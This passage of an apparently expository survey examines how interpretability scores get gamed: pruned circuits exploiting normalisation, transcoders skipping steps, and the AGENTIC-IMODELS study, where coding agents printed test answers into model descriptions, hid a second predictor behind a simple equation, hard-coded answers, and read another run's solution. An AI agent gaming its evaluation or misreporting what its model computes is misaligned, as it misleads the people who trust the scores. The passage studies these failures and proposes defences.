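Part of the trouble comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its length. Suppose that just before the final prediction, the complete model's residual stream has length 50 and a component of 10 towards the right answer. After normalisation, that component is 10/50 = 0.2. If pruning keeps a few nodes that contribute only 1 towards the right answer, but reduces the total length to 2, the normalised component is 1/2 = 0.5. The circuit is then more confident in the right answer than the complete model, even though it contains only a tenth of the original evidence.

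To prevent this, the fellow made each normalisation in the pruned model divide by the same number as in the complete model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They did better on same-gender sentences in the bigger of two sparse models, but worse in the smaller one. This change still leaves other ways to cheat.

The fellow also switched nodes to zero instead of to their average, because this usually gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, the fellow suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits, although matching a pronoun to a name would have taken about 100 nodes. The main advice from the replication is that researchers shouldn't focus only on improving the Pareto front of circuit size against loss, because this is likely to produce appealing but misleading explanations.

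The fellow attributes the problem to the pruning method, and the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is a good idea. They also don't directly show that the OpenAI circuits are unfaithful, since those circuits came from other models and tasks and used mean ablation. Gao and colleagues had argued that mean ablation "seems unlikely to overestimate interpretability", because moving a model away from its normal activations should usually harm it. The nonsense circuit makes that argument less convincing, since an optimiser will search for the unusual cases in which the change helps. The successful predictions about brackets are still good evidence for the bracket circuit.

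### Ablations the optimiser can't exploit

Nodes outside a circuit can be important and still cancel each other out, and an optimiser can exploit this. Suppose node A pushes the model towards "is" with a strength of 4, and node B pushes against it with the same strength. Together, they don't make the complete model any more likely to predict "is". But if pruning keeps A and switches off B, it finds a circuit for "is".

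One proposed remedy is to switch off only a random selection of the outside nodes in each test. B would then be on in about half of the tests, and the circuit would fail those. A stricter version lets an adversary choose which outside nodes to switch off, so the circuit has to work under the worst selection the adversary can find.

An adversary with complete freedom would reject good circuits too. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which tests ways to break a model's weights into components, explains that a model in superposition has many inactive circuits that each add a little noise. If 100 of them each add +1 or −1 at random, the total is typically around 10 in either direction. An adversary that switches off all the negative ones leaves a total of about 50, which could change the output even if the explanation is right. The paper therefore makes the adversary use the same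 selection for a whole batch of inputs. The adversary can still expose a systematic flaw, but it can't tailor its choice to the noise in each input.

The obvious next experiment is to repeat the comparison of sparse and dense models using ablations like these. The fellow recommends first finding a good test of faithfulness, then changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

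### Fewer weights, just as many nodes

Training an ordinary model and removing most of its weights afterwards would take much less compute than training with sparse weights. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tried this on transformers that classify photographs and looked for the circuit for each of 100 classes, such as the American alligator.

The search for circuits was more careful than in the earlier work. Each circuit had to reproduce the model's decisions, including its mistakes, so that it couldn't score well by following a better rule than the model does. Normalisation couldn't amplify the remaining nodes more than it did in the complete model. Zhang also compared circuits only after trimming them to reproduce their models equally well. The table gives the results for models trained further after some of their weights were removed.

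| | Complete model | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in an average circuit, relative to the complete model | 1 | about 1/3 | about 1/9 |
| Share of the remaining weights that are in the circuit | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Share of nodes that are in the circuit | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Modularity of the weights | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |

A score based on weights would rate the sparsest model's circuits as nine times simpler, even though they have slightly more nodes than before. The circuits have fewer weights only because the whole model has fewer. The modularity row shows that the weights also fall more neatly into separate groups, but the circuits for different classes share at least as many nodes as before. Without the limit on normalisation, the sparse models' circuits could look smaller, which confirms that the problem in the replication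 also affects comparisons between models.

Zhang used another test to check that the circuits matter. Zhang removed 70% of the weights without further training, then restored only those inside the circuit that the complete model had used for a class. This undid 93% of the total damage to the classes' predictions. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%. This test doesn't depend on a circuit's size, so a small but irrelevant circuit would fail it.

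Another common score rates a map of the important pixels in a photograph by deleting those pixels first and measuring how quickly the model loses confidence. Sparse models scored better because they lost confidence quickly even when pixels were deleted in random order. The map's advantage over a random order fell from 0.18 in the complete model to 0.01 in the model that had lost 90% of its weights.

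None of this contradicts the OpenAI results, because those models were sparse during training. Zhang suggests that training under a limit on weights can organise the computation differently, whereas removing weights later keeps the dense model's organisation. The replication fits this explanation, since its sparse models had circuits with fewer nodes on two of three tasks.

### Testing one weight at a time

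In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study individual weights instead of circuits and ask whether a person could say when a given weight matters.

They set one weight to zero and record where in a text the model's predictions change. Another language model then proposes up to 100 short conditions that might describe those places, each written as a small Python function. To test a condition, they restore the weight only where the condition holds. This must undo at least 75% of the damage, while restoring the weight everywhere else must undo no more than 25%. The condition can't hold in more than half of the text, since otherwise a condition that is always true would pass. One weight in the OpenAI model, for example, matters almost only at the words "import" and "from".

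The table shows the percentage of non-zero weights that passed. The strict test uses ten new samples of text and requires a weight to pass reliably on average. Both story models come from the replication, and Pythia-70m is an ordinary small language model.

| Model | Same text | New text | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse story model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
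| Dense story model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Keeping the best of 100 conditions makes many weights look interpretable by luck. The strict test removes most of these, and almost no interpretable weights remain in Pythia. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. On the original text, the sparse model has 1.6 times as many interpretable weights as the dense one, and on the strict test it has 6.4 times as many.

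This is probably the best evidence that sparse training itself helps. The test involves no pruning, so the objections from the replication don't apply, and nobody had trained the models to do well on it. But even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights fail the test. A condition also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does, and nobody had to use the descriptions for anything. Changing which language model writes the conditions shifts the percentages by up to about 30 points, although the order of the four models stays the same.

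Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that researchers could train models to raise this percentage. That would turn a fairly independent measure into a target. Most of the successful conditions just check the current token, so training would probably favour weights that respond to single tokens, whether or not this made the model's longer computations easier to follow.

### Explanations that skip a step

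Sparse training takes too much compute for large models, so researchers often build a sparse substitute for an existing dense one. A transcoder imitates a layer's neurons using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature in one layer can also contribute directly to the output of every later layer. This keeps circuits small when several layers repeat the same feature. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that this design also encourages the transcoder to leave out steps that the original model actually performs.

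The researchers built a tiny network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It has four true-or-false inputs, *a* to *d*. The first layer computes whether *a* differs from *b* and whether *c* differs from *d*, and the second layer computes whether both pairs differ. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly but had no active features in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table in which four first-layer features each activated for one of the four input combinations whose answer is "true", and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. Transcoders that could write only to their own layer recovered the real two-step method.

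The training penalty explains the difference. It penalizes active features, but an extra output from a feature that is already active adds little to it. In a common version, the penalty depends on the combined length of all of a feature's outputs. If one feature writes to nine layers with length 1 each, the combined length is √9 = 3, while nine separate features with one such output each would total 9. The transcoder can therefore reduce the penalty by doing as much as possible in the early layers.

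Real language models show signs of this too. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas single-layer transcoders had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma 2, nearly all the contributions to the model's predictions came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder.

This can change a reader's conclusion. Gemma has memorised a standard software licence and correctly predicts the word "sell" in a list of verbs. In the cross-layer version, the prediction looks like pure memorisation, but the single-layer version also contains general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 without. When the researchers turned the features down, Gemma predicted "selling" instead, and a similar change happened with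 a licence they had invented.

For Gemma, nobody knows the true circuit, and the researchers concede that the cross-layer version could be right about the licence. The result from the hand-built network is firmer, but that network has only 16 possible inputs, which makes a lookup table unusually easy to learn. The researchers propose penalizing each layer's output separately, so that nine outputs would carry a penalty of 9. They hadn't tested this, and a reader who tried it on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how the active features were distributed over the layers.

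## Regression models evolved by coding agents and graded by a language model

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, caught a search gaming its interpretability score. For most of the searches so far, we could work out from the scoring formula how a model might game it, but nobody had observed this happening. In this study, coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs, designed regression models for tabular data. A second language model then answered questions about each design to measure how understandable it was, and some designs earned their points by printing the answers.

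Singh and colleagues intend these models for agents rather than people to read. They expect agents to take over most data analysis, and they argue that existing interpretable models suit agents badly because many rely on plots. Their score therefore measures how well a language model can understand a model from text.

### The loop

The agent edits a single Python file that defines a type of regression model. The code has to fit the model to data, make predictions, and print a description of the fitted model. In each round the agent changes the code, runs a program that measures accuracy and interpretability, writes the results into a log, and decides what to try next. The log starts with the results of 16 existing methods, which the agent has to beat. The prompt instructs the agent to be creative, to build models from basic parts instead of adjusting known ones, and never to ask whether it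 should continue. If it stops anyway, it receives the message "Continue." A run typically lasts 50 to 200 rounds.

In this loop, the agent decides which earlier ideas to develop, and the researchers compute the Pareto front afterwards. There is no population, crossover or crowding distance.

The more important difference from NSGA-II is what the search can build. NSGA-II works with an encoding the designer has fixed, such as the six integers in XNAS, which left no way to add a discarded block. A coding agent can write any program, including the code that prints the model's description, and the interpretability score depends only on that description. The agent can therefore rewrite the description without changing the model, which a mutation can't do in a search over decision trees, because standard software displays the tree.

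### How the questions work

For each question, the software generates artificial data from a known function, such as 3*x*₀ + 2*x*₁ plus some noise, with a third variable *x*₂ that has no effect. It fits the model to this data and gives the printed description to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, together with the question. For ridge regression, a standard linear method, the description contains this equation:

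$$y = 2.98x_0+1.97x_1+0.03x_2+0.01$$

If asked what the model predicts when *x*₀ is 2 and the other variables are 0, GPT-4o should answer about 5.97. The software accepts answers within some tolerance, and the score is the share of questions GPT-4o gets right. The method resembles the quiz about formulas, with GPT-4o in place of the volunteers.

Singh and colleagues wrote 200 of these tests. Some ask for a prediction, and others ask which variables matter, how the prediction changes if one input rises, or which input would produce a given output. Some use data from curved or stepped functions. The agents worked with 43 development tests, and the researchers held out the other 157 to check the results.

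Accuracy was measured on 65 real data sets, using at most 1,000 rows of each. All the models were ranked by error on each data set, and each model's average rank was then divided by the number of models, giving a value between 0 and 1 where lower is better. With 16 existing methods and 467 evolved models in the pool, a value of 0.19 means an average place of about 92nd out of 483. Using ranks keeps a single odd data set from dominating the average, but it hides how much the errors differ. A model's rank also depends on the other models in the pool, almost all of which the agents designed.

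Six of the nine runs used Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) or Codex (OpenAI's) at three levels of reasoning effort each. The other three repeated one Claude setting with small changes to the prompt.

Among the existing methods, the more accurate models were harder to interpret. The most accurate, TabPFN, is a large neural network trained in advance to make predictions from tables. It had a rank of 0.16, but GPT-4o answered only 17% of the held-out questions about it correctly. Ordinary linear regression reached 69% and a small decision tree 66%, but such methods had ranks between 0.60 and 0.82. The agents produced models that did well on both measures. HingeEBM, designed by Claude Code, had a rank of 0.19 and a held-out score of 71%, so it was almost as accurate as TabPFN and apparently as easy to understand as linear regression.

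### Answers written into the descriptions

The prompt forbade the agents from writing out the test answers instead of building a model. Singh and colleagues checked for this by comparing development and held-out scores in four of the runs. One group of models did well on the 43 development tests and much worse on the 157 held-out tests. The researchers read these models' code and output and found that many printed the answers to the development tests in their descriptions. The most prominent cases came from Codex at its highest reasoning effort.

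If a test always uses the same function and the same inputs, the code can print a line such as "prediction at *x*₀ = 2: 6.0", and GPT-4o only has to copy it. This failure is adversarial, meaning that whoever builds the models knows how they will be graded.

The coding-agent runs also needed very little searching. Each produced between 42 and 103 working models, while each NSGA-II run on formulas went through about 100,000 candidates. A search based on random mutation has to produce a trick by chance before it can select for it, but a coding agent can read the tests and write the trick in one step. The number of candidates is therefore a poor guide to how far a search with a coding agent can push a score.

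Agents have behaved similarly in loops unrelated to interpretability. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, asked Claude Code and Codex to write software that identifies which verses of the Quran someone has recited from an error-prone transcript. Each agent did three runs. Codex's average error score was about a tenth of Claude's, but its final programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, at least some of which gave the answer for one recording. Claude's programs contained none. The instructions didn't prohibit hard-coding, and the error reports printed the correct verse numbers. Codex was only modestly ahead after 13 experiments, about the point where Claude stopped, and gained the rest of its lead later.

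More rounds seem to make this worse. In an earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026), agents optimising code improved the score without improving performance on the real task 26.4% of the time after 10 steps and 57.8% of the time after 100. The loops of Singh and colleagues ran for roughly 10 to 100 steps.

Askarbekuly and colleagues warn against reading their result as evidence that Codex has a lasting tendency to cheat and Claude doesn't. They cite an earlier benchmark on which both agents wrote test answers into their code.

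### What the correlation of 0.65 leaves out

Singh and colleagues drew a region around the models whose held-out scores were far below their development scores, and removed those models. The two scores had a correlation of 0.65 among the remaining 228 models. They take this as a sign that most of the evolved models generalise.

Singh and colleagues removed models because the two scores disagreed, which raises the correlation whatever the reason for the disagreement. Suppose two scores are unrelated and both follow a standard normal distribution. Deleting every model whose first score exceeds its second by more than one standard deviation would remove 24% of the models and raise the correlation among the rest from zero to about 0.30. The true effect here could be smaller or larger, depending on how many models they removed. Singh and colleagues do not report the correlation across all the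 models, which a designer would need to decide whether to trust the development score.

A large drop in score doesn't prove gaming either, because the development and held-out tests differ in content. Of the 43 development tests, 17 require predicting the output at a given point and two require finding an input that would produce a given output. The held-out set has 26 of each. A model that is easier to use for the first task than the second would therefore lose points even without gaming. It would have been better to remove only models whose descriptions contained test answers, and to report the correlation with and without them.

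The scores in the main results, however, all come from the held-out tests, where reciting the 43 development answers helps little. HingeEBM's 71% is therefore not the result of such reciting.

### Printing one model and predicting with another

A different problem, which the held-out tests do not remove, is that HingeEBM's description does not match how it computes its predictions. Its first stage fits a line with a few bends to each variable and adds the lines up. If this leaves enough of the variation unexplained, a second stage fits an explainable boosting machine, one of the existing methods in the comparison, to the remaining errors. The prediction is the sum of both stages, but the description leaves out the second stage and replaces the bent lines of the first with straight ones.

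Singh and colleagues illustrate this with data from the function 2*x*₀ + 0.5*x*₁ + *f*(*x*₂), where *f* has a slope of 1.5 when *x*₂ is positive and 0.3 when it is negative. HingeEBM prints

$$y = 1.9688x_0+0.5194x_1+1.5351x_2-0.1190$$

This equation describes the positive half of the data but is badly wrong about the other half. When *x*₂ is 2 and the other variables are 0, it gives 2.95, close to the true value of 3. When *x*₂ is −2, it gives −3.19, but the true value is −0.6. The model's own prediction is probably much closer to −0.6, because its first stage can be nonlinear and its second stage corrects the remaining error. Singh and colleagues describe the printed slope of 1.54 as an approximation to the average effect of *x*₂, but an average of 0.3 and 1.5 would be well below that. The description is also headed "Ridge Regression", which isn't the method the model uses.

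HingeEBM is one of several models with a display that the agent optimised separately from the predictor. Singh and colleagues picked out ten of the best models and report that eight of them have such a display. The table lists seven of the ten, with their scores on the held-out tests.

| Model | What it prints | Predictor missing from the description | Rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HingeEBM | Linear equation | Explainable boosting machine | 0.19 | 71% |
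| DualPathSparseSymbolic | Short formula | Boosted trees, random forest and ridge regression | 0.29 | 71% |
| HybridGAM | Coefficients and tables for single variables | Random forest | 0.29 | 68% |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | Short formula | Boosted trees | 0.36 | 80% |
| SparseSignedBasisPursuit | Equation with a few simple terms | None mentioned | 0.48 | 76% |
| WinsorizedSparseOLS | Linear equation with up to eight variables | None mentioned | 0.58 | 73% |
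| TinyDTDepth2 | Decision tree with four leaves | None mentioned | 0.59 | 71% |

The four models with a hidden predictor are all more accurate than the three without one. Without those four, the agents' achievement is smaller, but SparseSignedBasisPursuit still beats linear regression on both objectives, with a score of 76% against 69% and a clearly better rank.

Singh and colleagues are open about this and present it as a useful design pattern. A simple summary of a complicated model can be useful if the reader knows that it is a summary. But the Pareto front then combines one model's accuracy with another's readability. For example, someone could add a few lines of code to TabPFN that fit a ridge regression to the same data and print its equation. TabPFN would keep its rank of 0.16, and its interpretability score would probably rise from 17% to nearly 70%, about the same as linear regression.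 It would then match or beat almost every model the agents found, but it would be no easier to understand than before.

The two hidden constants in the formula searches were a milder version of this problem. A reader would need only those constants to compute the output exactly, but with HingeEBM's equation they would need the entire second stage.

### Which tests would catch it?

Some tests compare GPT-4o's answer with the fitted model's output, and others compare it with the function that generated the data. Only the first kind can directly detect a false description.

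Suppose the data come from 3*x*₀ + 2*x*₁, and a model prints this equation but predicts with a random forest. When *x*₀ is 2 and *x*₁ is 0, the equation gives 6 and the forest might give 5.2. GPT-4o reads the equation and answers 6. If the software compares this answer with the forest's output, it marks the answer wrong, provided the tolerance is less than 0.8. If it compares the answer with the true function, it marks the answer right, and would do so even if the forest had predicted 50. The second comparison usefully checks whether the description is true of the data, but it doesn't check whether it is faithful to the model.

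Even tests of the first kind can miss the gap, because all the questions are about models fitted to artificial data. Many of the artificial functions are straight lines, which HingeEBM's first stage captures almost perfectly. The second stage then has little or nothing to add, so the printed equation is close to what the model computes. On a messy real data set, the second stage may contribute much of the prediction. But the software uses the real data sets only to measure accuracy, and never shows GPT-4o the descriptions of the models fitted to them. A type of model can therefore earn its interpretability score with simple fits, even if the fits that determine its accuracy score are complicated.

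HingeEBM is most likely to fail the tests on curved and stepped functions, because a straight line misdescribes both the model and the data. These tests presumably account for some of the 29% it missed.

Singh and colleagues say that tree ensembles make the "batch" predictions in two of Codex's models, DualPathSparseSymbolic and TeacherStudentRuleSpline. This may mean that the models handle a single row differently. If they use the printed formula for a single row, then a test at a single point compares the formula with itself, and the answer will always match.

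A better test would use the 65 real data sets. For each one, a program could compute predictions from the printed equation or table alone and compare them with the model's own predictions on new rows. A simpler remedy is to measure accuracy from the printed description's predictions. HingeEBM would then be scored only on its linear equation, so a hidden second stage would not improve its measured accuracy.

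### Other graders and other data

Singh and colleagues checked whether their results depended on GPT-4o. They had two other language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, answer questions about 41 regression models from one run. The new scores correlated with the GPT-4o scores at 0.83 and 0.85, and evolved models still made up most of the Pareto front.

But some models scored much lower with GPT-5.4. One existing method, a set of boosted trees, fell from 53% to 15%, and TabPFN fell to about zero. Singh and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the description lacked the information needed, whereas GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. Part of a GPT-4o score can therefore reflect lucky guesses. HingeEBM passed only half of the tests with GPT-5.4.

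When the whole search was repeated with GPT-5.4 as the grader, the agent found different models. It favoured linear models, small trees, and models that adapt their form to each data set, instead of bent lines with hidden corrections. The best scores were between 71% and 73%. WinsorElasticNet scored 73%, compared with 69% for ordinary linear regression, which had the same rank. This improvement is much smaller than HingeEBM's lead over TabPFN.

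Language models can also get such questions right for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. On several data sets the models were right more than 70% of the time when given only the task and the class names, because they could do the classification themselves. When the researchers replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", the best-scoring "explanation" was one that only revealed which name belonged to which label. Singh and colleagues largely avoid the first problem by using artificial data with variables called *x*₀ and *x*₁, so a language model has no prior knowledge to draw on. The second problem resembles what the agents did when they printed the test answers. Poché and colleagues recommend always including a baseline that leaks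 the answers, to check whether the score rewards it, and here the agents in effect provided one.

Singh and colleagues tested the 103 models from one run on 16 new data sets. Ranks on the old and new data had a correlation of 0.78 across 41 models, and evolved models still led the Pareto front. So the accuracy gains don't seem to come only from overfitting to the 65 original data sets. But this test can't detect a hidden predictor, because a hidden predictor really does make a model more accurate.

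### Better analyses on BLADE

The strongest evidence of a practical benefit comes from giving the evolved models to other agents. *BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) contains data sets and research questions from published studies, such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, along with experts' analyses. Singh and colleagues gave 13 such questions to four agents, first with standard statistical tools and then with those tools plus a package of ten evolved models. GPT-4o compared each analysis with the experts' and rated its correctness, completeness and clarity from 1 to 10. The table gives the averages.

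| Agent | Standard tools | With evolved models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 73% |
| Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 8% |

The gains were consistent, with the average score falling in only one of 52 combinations of agent and data set, from 7.9 to 7.7. Drawing the agent's attention to a package doesn't alone explain them. When the prompt used the same words to recommend either of two existing packages of interpretable models, scores changed by less than 4% for the three agents and packages with reported results.

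BLADE is a much more independent check than most of the earlier searches had, because the agents that designed the models never saw it and its ratings don't come from the 200 questions. But the gains are hard to interpret for a few reasons.

The package came with a file explaining how to use its models, and some of the improvement may be due to that advice. GPT-4o was both the grader in the search and the judge on BLADE, so descriptions that suit GPT-4o may have had an advantage in both. These ratings also measure something different from the original benchmark, which compared individual analysis decisions, such as the choice of variables, with those of the experts. Gu and colleagues deliberately left out the interpretation of results because it is hard to score objectively.

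Singh and colleagues attribute some of the gains to the coefficients that HingeEBM prints. This is a little worrying, because those coefficients don't fully describe the model, and GPT-4o's ratings did not measure whether they did. With the coefficients, agents could report a small effect of gender on mortgage decisions, and Copilot with Gemini improved from 4.6 to 8.6 on that question. On data about contests between groups of capuchin monkeys, agents could report the direction of an effect instead of just whether it was statistically significant, and Codex improved from 5.9 to 8.3.

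A more complete answer may also be no better supported. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, including Singh, tested Codex with standard tools on 11 of the BLADE data sets. They ran it 100 times on each with changes that shouldn't matter, such as renamed columns or a leading remark in the question, and another 100 times after shuffling columns to destroy any relationship. A "yes" counted as well supported only if the agent leaned towards it consistently and answered differently on the shuffled data. Six of the 11 data sets failed, including the one about monkeys, where the agent's answers leaned towards "no" and overlapped heavily with its answers on shuffled data. The mortgage data passed. The extra detail about mortgages may therefore well be a real gain, but on the monkey data GPT-4o may have rewarded agents for saying more about weak evidence.

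Singh and colleagues write that the held-out score correlates strongly with performance on tasks like these. The BLADE experiment can't establish that, because it tested the ten models together. To test this, they would have to give agents one model at a time, including some with low scores, and see whether the higher-scoring models lead to better analyses.

They did no tests with people, and they say it is unclear how well their score reflects what a person would understand. The score could be too low for some models and too high for others. The explainable boosting machine scored only 49% in one of their comparisons, but its designers meant people to read it as a set of plots, and GPT-4o received long tables of numbers instead. GPT-4o may also cope easily with a formula that most people would find tedious. A lender therefore can't assume that a model with a score of 71% would help its loan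 officers explain decisions to borrowers.

### Keeping the answers out of reach

Singh and colleagues suggest putting the tests behind an interface that returns only the results, so the agent never sees the questions or the expected answers. They also call for tests and loops that are harder for more capable agents to exploit, and for user studies to check whether the score reflects interpretability for human readers.

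There is some evidence that hiding the answers works. In a second round of experiments, Askarbekuly and colleagues removed the correct verse numbers from the error reports, kept 107 of the 258 recordings for a final test, told both agents about that test, and isolated the runs from one another. Codex no longer wrote verse numbers into its code. Its programs were also slightly better than Claude's at identifying and separating verses in the new recordings, so preventing the trick didn't make its programs less useful. Because all four changes were made at once, we don't know which mattered.

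The researchers had to tighten the isolation between runs after one Codex run read another's unfinished solution through a shared version history and Claude twice saved notes for "future runs". An agent that can run commands may also find a test file stored anywhere on the same machine.

Because the software generates the artificial data, it could also draw new coefficients and inputs each time it scores a model, so that an answer copied from an earlier test would be wrong. But neither new questions nor hidden ones would stop a model from printing one equation and predicting with another. To prevent that, the software has to compare the printed equation with the model's predictions on real data when it computes the score.

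The gap can't arise if people read the same program that makes the predictions. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) describes such a system, called CLIPPER. A language model sees up to 100 examples and writes one short rule as Python code. The system checks the rule on all the training data, gives it a weight, then chooses new examples, favouring those that the existing rules get wrong. The final classifier adds up the weights of the rules that apply. The prompt asks for simple rules, but only their fit to the data guides the search, so there is no interpretability score to game.

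With 1,200 training examples, CLIPPER had an average error of 22.5% on seven tabular data sets, compared with 23.4% for a conventional rule learner that also processed 100 examples at a time. The median rule set had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the settings. Only the prompt keeps each rule simple, because the software would accept a more complicated Python function. Such a function would make the rule set harder to read, but the rule set would still describe exactly how the classifier makes its predictions.

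## Explanation scores and feature scores for language models

Researchers routinely grade explanations of language models with automatic scores, and a designer could easily add some of them to a Pareto search. None of the studies in this section ran such a search. One team inflated its scores to show that it was possible, and the others graded models that nobody had selected for a high score. Their results are therefore evidence about what could go wrong in a search, unlike the printed test answers in the last section, which a search produced.

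### Highlighting the words that matter

The older scores evaluate highlights, which are the words that a separate method marks as mattering most to a model's prediction. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence in its prediction falls without the marked words. Sufficiency measures how far its confidence rises with only the marked words. Suppose a model that classifies film reviews is 70% sure that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, and the marked words are "like", "acting", "is" and "great". If the model is 40% sure without those words and 80% sure from those words alone, comprehensiveness is 0.3 and sufficiency is 0.1.

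Adding the two scores cancels out the original confidence and leaves 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The sum can therefore never exceed 1.

Both scores rely on fragments such as "I this movie. The", which nobody would write. A model can respond to these fragments in any way without affecting its predictions on real reviews. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law Applies to NLP’s Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this by training a second model to recognise whether a text is a complete review, the marked words alone, or the remainder. Complete reviews go to the original model. For the marked words, the system reports 100% confidence in the predicted class, and for the remainder it reports 0%. In the example, this raises sufficiency to 0.3 and comprehensiveness to 0.7, which add up to the maximum of 1.

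The table gives the sum of the two scores for three standard highlighting methods, on film reviews and on yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Data | Highlighting method | Original model | With the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| | LIME | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Yes-or-no questions | Attention | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.04 | 0.98 |
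| | LIME | 0.16 | 1.00 |

The second model recognised complete texts 99% of the time, so the predictions and highlights on ordinary inputs rarely changed. The trick worked even for words highlighted at random. On clinical trial reports, it raised their score from −0.16 to 0.50, while the best real method scored 0.04 without it.

Hsia and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to make people try to beat it. This is their reply to the objection that any score fails if people set out to do so. Lowering the error on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, took real advances in computer vision, so optimising that number was useful. But researchers can optimise comprehensiveness and sufficiency without producing anything useful.

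The trick changes the model, as a Pareto search does, and leaves the highlighting method alone. Accuracy stays the same, so the altered model would dominate the original. A search that only chooses layers is unlikely to build a detector for incomplete text by chance, but it could find a milder version, such as a model that loses confidence whenever any words are missing. That model gets a higher comprehensiveness score with any highlights, much as Zhang's sparse image models got better pixel-deletion scores. Subtracting the score for random deletions removes most of that advantage.

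### Hiding the answer in the highlights

Some models use a selector to pick a few words and a classifier to predict from those words alone. The selected words may not faithfully explain the prediction, even though the classifier receives nothing else. If the two parts are trained together, the selector can determine the label itself and encode it in its selection, for instance by selecting a full stop for a positive review and a comma for a negative one.

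*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proposed a test called EVAL-X to detect such codes. A separate evaluator learns to predict the correct label from random subsets of the words, so it cannot learn the code. If the evaluator does much worse on the selected words than the model does, the selection is probably a code.

Hsia and colleagues got past the test in two ways. In one, they took the model's prediction and marked the words in the review that are most typical of that class across the training data, so the marked words depended on the model only through its final answer. With ten marked words, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the model. Hsia and colleagues had set a 10% drop as the threshold for detection, so this method passed narrowly. When more words were marked, the gap closed completely.

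The other way was to consult the evaluator. Anyone with access to it can search the review for a single word that makes the evaluator give the desired answer. Without that access, a vote among four trained imitations of the evaluator passed the accuracy threshold at 50 words or more.

The typical-words trick works because words like "superb" are evidence that a review is positive. EVAL-X tests whether the marked words support the label, which they can do even if the model ignored them.

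### Newer measures of faithfulness

These scores remain in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports comprehensiveness and sufficiency, averaged over highlights of several lengths. *Noiser* (2025) uses softer versions, which randomly mask part of each word's internal representation according to the word's importance, instead of deleting whole words. But a partly masked text is still unlike anything the model normally reads, so the model might learn to recognise it too.

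Faithfulness scores also depend on the evaluator's choices. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) points out that these scores have at least three settings, and often more, which makes them easier to manipulate than scores with one setting or none. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), different measures rank the same pair of explanations differently. A Pareto search would therefore return different models depending on which measure the designer picked.

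A more useful development is the formal definition of gaming in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), which considers explanations that a model writes about its own predictions. A common test changes part of the input and, if the prediction changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that part. The paper calls a test gameable to a level α if some model can reach α even though what it mentions is statistically independent of what affected its prediction. This test is gameable to 100%, because a model that mentions everything gets a perfect score without revealing which parts mattered. The proof takes one line, and designers could check any score in the same way before making it an objective.

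*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes several measures for written reasoning and checks whether each one ranks the more faithful of two models higher. It relies mainly on measures of how sensitive the answer is to the reasoning. Such a check is a sensible way to choose a measure, but the models in it have not been through a search that rewards that measure.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

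Much of the current work grades features inside a language model instead of highlights in its input. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero. It turns the activations *x* into features *h*, and then tries to reconstruct *x* from them:

$$h=\text{ReLU}(W_E x+b_E),\qquad \hat{x}=W_D h+b_D$$

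ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights *W* and *b* to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises active features. One autoencoder for Apertus-8B, a Swiss language model, turns 4,096 activations into 65,536 features, of which about 160 are active for each token. A feature's column in *W_D* is the direction in which it pushes the reconstruction when it is active. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single concept, which individual neurons often don't.

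The designer of an autoencoder has to choose its number of features, its sparsity and its architecture. Architectures differ mostly in how they keep features inactive. For example, the standard one uses the penalty above, while TopK keeps the *k* largest features and sets the rest to zero.

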